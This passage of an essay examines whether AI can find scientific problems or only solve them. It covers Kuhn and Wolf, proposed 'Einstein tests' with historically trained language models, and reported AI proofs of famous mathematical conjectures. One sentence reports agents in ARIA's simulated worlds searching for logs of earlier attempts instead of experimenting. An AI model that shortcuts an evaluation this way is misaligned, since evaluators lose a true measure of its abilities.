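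Researchers also sometimes notice that an accepted question is badly posed. Physicists in the 1880s thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and in 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried and failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how many physicists then looked for whatever was masking the effect. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to cancel the expected signal. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity did not require an ether, so there was no masked effect to explain.

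When someone tells an AI agent to speed up a training script and lets it decide where to look, the agent's choices fall between finding a problem and solving one. Anyone who claims that AI only solves problems therefore has to say how much of the problem people defined in advance.

### Where the distinction comes from

Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld gave the best-known statement of the distinction in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938). They thought that formulating a problem was often more essential than solving it, "which may be merely a matter of mathematical or experimental skill". Their example was Galileo, who posed the problem of measuring the speed of light but could not solve it. What happened later fits their view less well, because the anomaly that answered Galileo's question came from routine work on a well-specified task. Astronomers were timing eclipses of one of Jupiter's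 moons to help people find their longitude. In 1676 the astronomer Ole Rømer noticed that the eclipses came late when the Earth was farther from Jupiter, and concluded that light takes time to arrive.

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to measure problem-finding in *The Creative Vision* (1976). They brought 31 male art students, one at a time, into a studio with 27 objects. Each student chose some of them, arranged them on an empty table and drew a still life. Nobody told the students what the drawing should express, so they had to set their own problem. Observers recorded how many objects a student handled, how closely he examined them, how unusual his choices were and how long he left the composition open to change. Judges then rated the drawings. Students who explored more before drawing got higher ratings for originality, but their advantage in craftsmanship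 was much smaller.

About seven years later, many of the students had given up art. Those who had explored more tended to be more successful as artists, and a second follow-up, some 18 years after the experiment, still found a positive link. The links were modest, and in a sample of 31 people a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The students who explored more may also have cared more about art. And a program could copy the behaviour the study measured, by examining all 27 objects from every side in a few seconds, without being able to tell which arrangement was worth drawing.

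### Normal and revolutionary science

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian Thomas Kuhn applied a similar distinction to whole fields. In normal science, researchers share a paradigm, a model achievement from which they learn which questions matter and what an answer should look like. Kuhn compared their work to solving puzzles, because they can assume that a solution exists. If anomalies (results that don't fit the paradigm) pile up, the field may enter a crisis and eventually adopt a new paradigm, which changes the questions as well as the answers.

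Critics thought Kuhn distinguished too sharply between normal and revolutionary science. Stephen Toulmin argued that small revolutions happen in science all the time, so the two differ only in degree. Karl Popper accepted that normal science exists but saw many gradations between Kuhn's two kinds of scientist. Kuhn himself wrote in 1969 that a revolution might affect a community of fewer than 25 people. By that standard, dropping word-by-word processing from translation networks was probably a revolution. If revolutions can be any size, the claim that AI can do only normal science is incomplete until someone says how large a revolution would refute it.

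In Kuhn's account, normal science also helps start revolutions. Researchers notice an anomaly only when they have precise expectations, and they get those from years of detailed work within the paradigm. This counts against premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that incremental work doesn't exercise the ability to produce insights.

### The claim that AI can do only the normal kind

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the claim in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. He was answering a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continued. He writes that he had always been an excellent student and was shocked to find he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks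 people are wrong to picture Einstein as a scaled-up good student. Nolan (2025) reports in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’* that Wolf still held this view in June.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about AI but sees the same gap. He has said that current systems can prove conjectures but can't come up with important ones, and that a system that can play Go at a champion's level is still far from being able to invent it.

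The argument's premises are that training rewards models for giving known answers and that a revolution requires someone to reject some of those answers. Wolf points out that the hardest tests of AI at the time consisted of difficult questions with clear, closed answers, the kind he was good at answering in school.

Wolf's premise about training is too strong. When a program scores a model's output by running it, the model can earn a reward for an answer that nobody knew. DeepMind's AlphaGo astonished experts with move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Wolf replies that the move still answered a question set by the rules of Go. He also expected AI to produce more elegant proofs than the best mathematicians, and would not count those as paradigm shifts either. AI proofs of long-open conjectures don't refute him, because people had posed the conjectures. A better version of his premise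 is that training rewards answers to questions that come with a test.

The other premise is true but proves less than it seems to. Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905 because he kept two other accepted ideas that together conflicted with it: Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and the principle that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion. Someone who had learned the accepted physics badly would not have seen the conflict. The issue is what a model does when it meets such a conflict, which is hard to predict from how much it has memorised.

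Wolf's own examples are less clear than he suggests. He says biologists had regarded CRISPR as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and that 25 years passed before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier thought of using it to edit genes. Researchers found the DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't demonstrate the immune function until 2007. Doudna and Charpentier's key paper followed five years later, while a group in Lithuania was doing very similar work. Wolf also says paradigm shifts usually win Nobel prizes, but Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists had posed that problem decades earlier, and a regular contest had scored attempts at it since 1994.

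In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further than Wolf. He argues that language models are good at deduction (applying a rule to a case) and induction (inferring a rule from many cases), but are structurally incapable of abduction (proposing a new hypothesis to explain an observation). He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had too little data to find it by induction. But a case study of how one person made a discovery is weak evidence about what a language model can't do.

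In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI producing the first two, but put only a question mark under the third. They see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity, and think it lacks the skill of posing the right questions or inventing the right principles. The missing example is fair evidence about what AI had achieved by July 2026, though very few physicists have produced a new mathematical framework either.

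### A model that has never heard of relativity

In February 2026 Hassabis proposed testing whether an AI system trained only on what people knew by 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that could do this would be AGI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Wolf had already suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to know about. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) discusses a version of Hassabis's test with a cutoff of 1905. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other known breakthroughs. The system could request an experiment, and human examiners would supply a result only if scientists of the time could have run that experiment.

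The cutoff date strongly affects what the test measures. By the end of 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, and a prediction that gravity bends light. Hermann Minkowski had described space and time as a single four-dimensional whole. A system given this work would already have the question of how to extend relativity to gravity, which other physicists were also working on. The 1911 test is therefore mostly a very hard test of problem-solving. A cutoff just before Einstein's 1905 papers leaves more of the problem to find, although Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already written down much of the mathematics.

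Examiners would also have to decide which facts to mention in the prompt. Shalyt and colleagues say that Einstein did not build general relativity from data about Mercury's orbit, while *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists the unexplained drift in that orbit among his starting points. Einstein hoped to explain the drift as early as 1907, and in 1913 he used it to check a draft of the theory, which gave less than half the observed drift. A prompt that mentions Mercury gives the system a useful check that it might otherwise have missed.

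For a pass to be fair, the system should have to choose its own best answer from a fixed number of attempts, explain which accepted belief it gives up, and derive a testable prediction. Having the right words somewhere in the output is not enough. If one answer in 1,000 contains the key idea, 5,000 answers will include it with a probability above 99%, and an examiner who already knows relativity will spot it. The examiner would then have done the part that Ruthenis says people always do.

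Failing the test would not show much. Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed it too, including many who were perfectly good at research.

### Leaks and thin data

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend it is in an earlier year, such as 1911, doesn't reliably remove its later knowledge. Disguising the problem doesn't work well either. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms, to separate reasoning from memory. But *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how hard that is with relativity. It describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to say which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the evidence. The model was right in 87% of 60 trials with the real names and in 48% with made-up ones, which is about what guessing would give.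 Even with made-up names, it got relativity right every time, because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are. Without those trials, its score with made-up names falls to 35%.

The alternative is to train a model from scratch on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on books and records dated 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes, and made the model's practice answers entirely from words in the old documents. Even so, information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into the model. The team traced these leaks to journals and other series that libraries catalogue under the year of the first volume.

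The leaks look rare. In one test, TypewriterLM could describe at most 0.6% of events after its cutoff, but only about 20% of events before it. If it can describe the same share of the later events in its training data, that data covers at most about 3% of later events. Even that is a concern, because relativity was front-page news after 1919, and one newspaper article could reveal the answer.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model with 13 billion parameters and a cutoff at the end of 1930, but it knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They also used Anthropic's Claude to rate the model's replies during training, and admit this inevitably made its behaviour more modern.

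Old text is also scarce and hard to transcribe accurately. TypewriterLM was trained on about 54 billion words and word fragments, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on nearly 300 times as many in 2024. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts.

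Language is a further difficulty for relativity. Both teams used mainly English text, but Einstein published in German, and the geometry he needed came from an article that two Italians wrote in French. Dedicated collections of scientific papers also make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's data, though some of the books are scientific too.

### What the historical models have done

By late 2026 the most direct attempt was Machina Mirabilis, by independent researcher Michael Hla. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Nature* feature, reports that Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it could not develop the idea, and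 it usually failed, often imitating the style of old physics without connecting the facts.

Hla also gave the model the thought experiment about a person in a lift that led Einstein towards general relativity, so he had done some of the problem-finding for it. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model card for a stricter version, the standard version was trained on some text from after 1900. Luo and colleagues add that modern language models wrote the answers used to train it to follow instructions. The one good reply is therefore weak evidence of discovery.

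The failures are weak evidence too, because Hla's model was so poor. It has 3.29 billion parameters, and in Luo and colleagues' tests it chose the right ending for 32% of short everyday scenes, against 25% for guessing. The larger talkie model scored 50%, about the same as a 2019 version of GPT-2 with an eighth of its parameters, and a modern model with 4 billion parameters scored 66%. Part of the gap arises because the test is in modern English. Nobody would have expected GPT-2 to derive relativity, so we can't infer from these results whether a model as capable as those of 2026 could do it if trained on the same historical texts.

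Levine and colleagues tested a more modest kind of originality by showing talkie some examples of Python, a programming language invented 60 years after its training cutoff, and asking it for new programs. It managed simple one-line programs and small edits. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

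Invented worlds avoid the problem of old text, since nobody has published their laws. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, lets AI agents experiment in simulated worlds with hidden rules. Some agents looked for logs of earlier attempts instead of experimenting, so the researchers still had to guard against leaks. ARIA reports the best of three runs in each world, which would turn a 30% chance of success in a single run into 66%. It also tells the agents to find the rules, so they don't have to find the problem themselves.

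Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan led a study of whether AI can move from prediction to explanation. They trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. Zhang reports that when they examined the law of gravity implied by its predictions, they got a different wrong law for each solar system. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that they were asking only whether AI had made this leap so far, which is a more careful claim than Zahavy's. Shalyt and colleagues suggest that if AI systems could discover simple theories in invented worlds but not in the real one, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated or too hard to test, and AI's limitations would not be the only reason for the failure.

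### Before there is a question

Most tools for AI-assisted research start from a stated question. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *More Than Can Be Said*, tried to start earlier, when a researcher has only a vague feeling that something is wrong. Their benchmark, TF-Bench, contains 52 short prompts across four fields, including cancer prognosis and climate science. Forty describe a half-formed worry about one of the fields. The other 12 are loose metaphors that the system has to turn into research proposals. One describes luggage that didn't fit until someone rearranged it, and the proposal has to be about extreme weather.

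Their system asks the user two rounds of questions, then lists the hidden assumptions behind a research direction. It scores each assumption on how feasible it is to drop and how novel the result would be, and picks the one with the highest product of the two scores. It then writes a proposal and checks whether a simpler method would do. Average ratings were 4.25 for novelty and 4.40 for impact, compared with 3.67 and 3.81 for simply prompting a model.

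This shows that a procedure for challenging assumptions can make proposals look more original. Nobody has carried out the rated proposals, though, and a later section discusses how well such ratings predict results. Yu and Qiu present their system as an extension of a researcher's intuition, and the prompts supply both the field and the unease, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an AI system would have arrived at that unease by itself.

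### Whether the three big ideas were found problems

The sceptical argument depends on its examples being cases of problem-finding, and the transformer mostly wasn't one. Vaswani and colleagues had an established task, a standard score and rivals with the same aim. Removing recurrence altogether was bold, but it was a choice about how to solve an existing problem.

Scaling laws are a better example. While most researchers were trying to lower a model's error, a few asked how the error depends on the amount of data. Banko and Brill had asked this by 2001, long before anyone thought of it as a breakthrough. Kaplan and colleagues added the valuable question of how to divide a compute budget, but answered it incorrectly. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the answer, and Einstein and Infeld might have called that correction a matter of experimental skill.

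In work on human feedback, researchers found the problem early. By 2011 they were already relying on people's ability to recognise a good result even when nobody can write a rule for scoring it. Making this work with deep networks was problem-solving. OpenAI later judged a language model by whether people liked its replies. This was a new choice of measure, so it falls between finding a problem and solving one.

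By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the gain in efficiency, and both answered questions that others had already asked. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses these examples to support premise 2. But an efficiency gain is by definition progress on a fixed measure, in this case prediction error, so the calculation can't measure the contribution of the people who decided that predicting text was worth so much effort.

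That decision is probably the best example of problem-finding in this history, though it isn't one of the usual three. In 2017 Alec Radford and two colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They noticed that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had trained it to. Radford went on to lead the work on the first GPT models, which tested how much else a network would learn from predicting text. OpenAI was already building larger text predictors when the curves published by Kaplan and colleagues gave it reason to expect that GPT-3 would be worth the cost.

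## What AI proofs of famous conjectures show about insight

Mathematicians can state a problem exactly and still have no idea what kind of argument would solve it, which makes mathematics the hardest test of the claim that AI models do only incremental work. In March 2026, the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seems to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Williams (2026) quotes him in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, published eight months later.

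### From the easiest problems to the most famous

Earlier in 2026 Tao described AI as solving the easiest open problems. In May an OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be one unit apart. Williams calls the conjecture the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

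On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve or make progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, his field had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the model had solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

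According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by late November no AI result with a Lean proof had needed a retraction.

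Some of the results contradicted what specialists believed. The October release included algorithms that multiply whole numbers and compute the Fourier transform (which splits a signal into frequencies) in slightly fewer than n log n steps. The mathematician David Harvey noted that researchers had widely believed n log n to be the limit for multiplication. Andreas Maier reported that in November OpenAI proved that about n√(log n) operations are necessary and sufficient for the Fourier transform in the standard model. For a million numbers, log n is about 20 and √(log n) is about 4.5.

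OpenAI also refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm's exponent grows like n log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Researchers had derived many other results by assuming the hypothesis. A proof checker can verify a refutation as well as a proof, so a model trained on such problems gets no reward for agreeing with the experts.

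### The Riemann hypothesis

If each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the error in this estimate for primes up to n never grows much faster than √n. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one vertical line.

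AI systems approached the Riemann hypothesis in stages. In August Claude raised the share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but Anthropic said it didn't expect those techniques to lead to a full proof. By October an AI proof had shown that none of these zeros is more than 3/8 from the line, the first limit proved below the obvious 1/2. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

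The proof is based on an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers, and Stepanov found a simpler proof. His method counts points by building a polynomial that is zero at all of them. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, with a zero of multiplicity m counting m times, so if it has such a zero at each of N points, N is at most D/m. A polynomial of degree 1,000 allows up to 1,000 points if m is 1, but only 100 if m is 10.

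High multiplicity makes the bound tight, as long as the degree doesn't grow just as fast. Mathematicians establish multiplicity by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Claude solved this by imitating multiplicity with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with different symmetries. Each lift in a chain stands in for raising the multiplicity by one. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge picks this suggestion, from tens of similar moments, as the one that would most astonish other mathematicians.

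Both ingredients are decades old. The surprise was that one could supply what the other lacked, which fits the second of Tao's two possibilities better than the first. But Alpöge describes one of the ideas he started from as "new and shocking" in the letter reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct it for themselves.

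### VP ≠ VNP

The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both add up n! products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. The signs make a shortcut possible, so a 20 × 20 determinant takes only a few thousand steps, although its formula contains about 2.4 × 10^18 products. The best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps.

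In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that can be computed with at most n^k additions and multiplications, for some fixed k. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Valiant's conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says many experts saw Valiant's conjecture as a prerequisite for settling P ≠ NP.

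Anthropic released a proof on November 23, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c > 0. Since n^k equals 2^(k log n), this bound eventually exceeds n^k for every fixed k, but it is still far below 2^n.

Fortnow describes the argument in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The argument uses a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory Volker Strassen developed in the 1980s to compare algebraic objects by combining many copies of them. This divides the problem into two cases. A bound based on the rank of a matrix settles one, and diagonalization settles the other. Georg Cantor used diagonalization in 1891 to show that no list can contain all the real numbers. Given any list of infinite decimals, he changed the first digit of the first number,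 the second digit of the second, and so on. The new digits form a number that differs from every number on the list.

Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". As far as he could tell a day later, the hard part was a highly non-trivial "compression" that comes before it in both papers. Neither paper uses geometric complexity theory, in which researchers had spent more than two decades developing much more elaborate tools for this problem. The proof is therefore a good example of an unexpected use of known methods, and the model found it through an approach that specialists had mostly passed over.

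Fortnow considers it the year's most important result in computational complexity. He adds that it doesn't provide the technique a proof of P ≠ NP would need for handling the full power of ordinary computation.

### New idea, known tool or long calculation

How short a proof becomes once people understand it is one sign of how much it depends on calculation. Soon after OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. In December Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem in five pages, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself, and the paper gives an operator that does not. A five-page proof can't rest on a long calculation, although finding the operator may have taken a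 long search.

Specialists have gone furthest in understanding the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture says that if a polynomial of low degree in many yes-or-no variables takes noticeably different values, then at least one variable has a noticeable influence on it. It implies that quantum computers can't be vastly faster than ordinary ones on most inputs to a certain kind of yes-or-no problem. *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) organises the proof into four main steps and connects each one to existing work, including a lemma of Reimer's from probability theory. Because specialists could make these connections so quickly, the ideas were probably not far from what they already knew. Aaronson says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that people would very likely have found a proof themselves,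 given some more years.

The Riemann proof is harder to judge. Michael Rubinstein checked a 76,000-line version that appeared five days after the original and is less than half a percent as long. Some of that reduction may come from tidier programming. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow, but until people can explain one, it won't be clear how many separate ideas the proof contains.

Two AI systems produced similar proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, which would have been unlikely if the idea had been a rare stroke of luck. The strongest models may now be able to find ideas of this kind routinely. The systems could also have the same strengths because their developers train them in similar ways, in which case they would also share blind spots.

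### Who posed the question and who chose the approach

| Result | Who posed the question | Who chose the approach | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta zeros, August | Jarred Sumner | Claude, with guidance from Sumner | Claude |
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude | Mostly Claude |
| VP ≠ VNP (Anthropic's proof) | Leslie Valiant, 1979 | Apparently Claude | Claude |
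| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, 2009 | David Turturean and an AI research system | Turturean and the system |
| Minimum spanning trees | Computer scientists, decades ago | Mostly GPT-6.2 Astra | The model; the authors checked and simplified |

According to the August paper, which Claude signed as its author, Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and Claude produced the argument. Alpöge played a larger part in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. He had prepared for the problem since his student days by learning every tool he thought might matter. When OpenAI published its October manuscripts, he recognised one argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He combined it with another idea in a simplified setting and steered Claude towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. He writes that Claude then "far outpaced me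 near the finish line", and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the later steps required.

His account supports Ruthenis's view that people spot the decisive ideas, since Alpöge picked out one argument among 722 manuscripts. People also set the direction of the work on fluid equations that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published in September. It followed a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains.

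Other results seem to have needed much less human steering. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, a Claude model discovered the result, wrote the paper and produced the formal proof, while researchers helped with the presentation. The spanning-tree problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and they credit AI with all the main ideas. Aaronson says his wife, also a theorist, had spent about two years on the problem. These two cases are evidence against the view that a person always has to choose the approach, though a person had posed the question in all five cases.

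### What remains of Tao's description

It is hard to define the "easiest" problems without counting whatever a model has solved as easy. A fair test needs a problem that people called hard beforehand, as they had the Riemann hypothesis for decades. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that until November one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it, but that the Riemann hypothesis was the warning sign people had most often chosen in advance.

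Forecasters had not expected it to be solved so soon. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and Williams reports that Tao had speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

Tao's description still holds for the October release as a whole, since the model failed on more than 90% of the list. But these failures may not last. Aaronson was surprised that his own conjecture was missing from the release and assumed that OpenAI had tried it. About a month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced that it had proved the conjecture using an unreleased Claude model. Progress on matrix multiplication was even faster. In October, OpenAI reduced the exponent that governs how many arithmetic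 operations it requires from 2.37117 to 2.25, and in November it proved that no arithmetic circuit can do better. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, admits in its post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had never considered that anyone might prove 2.25 optimal.

### Deep ideas or supplied goals

On the optimistic reading, practice on well-specified tasks has produced the ability that premise 2 says it can't produce. A proof has a fixed goal, but nobody specifies the steps that lead to it. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it is worth proving, so a system that proposes a chain of √X theta lifts has made that judgment itself. The proofs also count against Ruthenis's view that models succeed only on problems close to ones whose solutions they have already seen, because nobody had seen a solution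 to anything close to these.

On a sceptical reading, someone supplied a precise statement each time, along with a reliable test that takes little computing. A system can then fail thousands of times and lose only computing time. Lean can't check a goal like "find a better way to build AI", and small tests can miss ideas that work only at scale. Williams raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on anything that can definitely be tested, including, he thinks, making AI better at making AI.

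The sceptical reading is right that the proofs answered questions other people had posed, but this supports the original argument less than it may seem to, because the transformer and the Chinchilla correction did the same. If AI systems can find deep ideas wherever a test is available, they might find successors to those two, and the main obstacle would be the cost of testing at scale. The proofs don't show whether AI systems could make the kind of decision that led OpenAI to train models to predict text.

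### Evidence that would separate the two readings

An AI proof of P ≠ NP would test how deep an AI system's ideas can go, but it would not settle whether AI can produce conceptual breakthroughs, because people posed the P versus NP question in the 1970s. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the problem needs new techniques that AI "won't come up with on its own". A month later, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he compared using language models on the problem to having cavemen work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that people might once have said the same of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Proving it required ruling out every other arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did so. Aaronson, who puts the probability that P ≠ NP is true at 96%,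 has no idea whether a proof will take a week or more than a year.

Better evidence of insight would be a question that an AI system posed unprompted and that mathematicians then chose to work on. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture sets a reasonable standard. Aaronson and Ambainis explained in 2009 why it mattered for quantum computing, and it then attracted people who barely cared about that application, some of whom built whole research programmes around it. Valiant's work sets a higher standard because he both defined the classes VP and VNP and conjectured that they differ.

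New concepts would also be evidence of insight if other people used them on problems the system had never worked on. The argument that Alpöge took from OpenAI's October release comes close, since a model produced it and within six weeks it had led to a proof of a much larger result. But Alpöge was the one who saw how to use it. Stronger evidence would be a model that found such an argument and also identified, before anyone else did, what it would lead to.

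Mathematicians may be slow to adopt even good concepts from an AI system. Aaronson wonders when, if ever, people will have time to digest the solutions that already exist. If nobody has taken up an AI-made theory by 2028, that may be because it isn't worth taking up or just because few people have read it.

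## New combinations of existing ideas

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis combined Stepanov's point-counting method with theta lifts, both of which were decades old. Many economists think most new ideas come from recombining existing ones. If they are right, premise 2 of the sceptical argument looks weaker, because a language model is trained on text covering far more ideas than any person has read about, and it can try combining any of them.

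### More combinations than anyone can test

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman compared research to cross-pollinating existing plants to develop new varieties. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 100 ideas form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 ideas form 499,500. Each useful idea that results can then be paired with the others. If one in every 100 untried pairs produced a useful idea, 100 ideas would grow to about 150, then 212, 324, 624 and 2,044 in five rounds, and growth would keep accelerating.

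Real economies don't grow like this, because someone has to develop each pair. In Tsur and Zemel's version of the model (*Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, 2006), a pair's chance of success depends on the research money spent on it. Ten times as many ideas form about 100 times as many pairs, so the money available per pair falls unless budgets grow as fast as the number of pairs. Eventually there are more pairs than anyone can develop, and knowledge grows only as fast as the economy that pays for research. Weitzman concludes that growth depends less on our ability to generate ideas than on our ability to turn them into something usable.

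Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, notes that the number of combinations then has almost no effect on the growth rate. He also repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. In Jones's own model, ideas are recipes that include or leave out each of N ingredients, so there are 2^N recipes. If the values of ideas follow an exponential distribution, the best of K ideas is worth about ln K, so the best of 2^N recipes is worth about 0.69N. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 therefore doubles the value of the best recipe, and progress can continue at a steady rate without the heavy tail that premise 1 requires. But the number of recipes rises from about a million to about a trillion, and researchers have to learn which is best.

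In both models, an AI system that only proposed combinations would add little, since people already have more than they can test. It would add much more if it could test combinations with little effort, as it can with proofs, or predict which ones would be useless. Patent data also suggest that new combinations are not scarce. Jones cites a finding that half of American patents in the 1800s joined existing technologies in a new way, and that over three quarters have done so in recent decades. New combinations are therefore too common for having one to make a patent a breakthrough.

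### How unusual the best combinations are

A paper's reference list is a rough record of the ideas it joins. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and three colleagues (2013) searched the reference lists of 17.9 million papers for atypical combinations, pairings of earlier work that are rarer than chance would predict. For every pair of references in a paper, they counted how often papers published that year cited the two references' journals together. To estimate how often this would happen by chance, they shuffled the citations at random while keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same.

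Each pair of journals then gets a score, z = (observed − expected)/σ. The expected count is the pair's average count across the shuffled versions, and σ is the standard deviation of those counts. If a pair averages 100 occurrences in the shuffled versions, with a σ of 10, but actually occurs 60 times, its z is −4. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia*, a very common partner, and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

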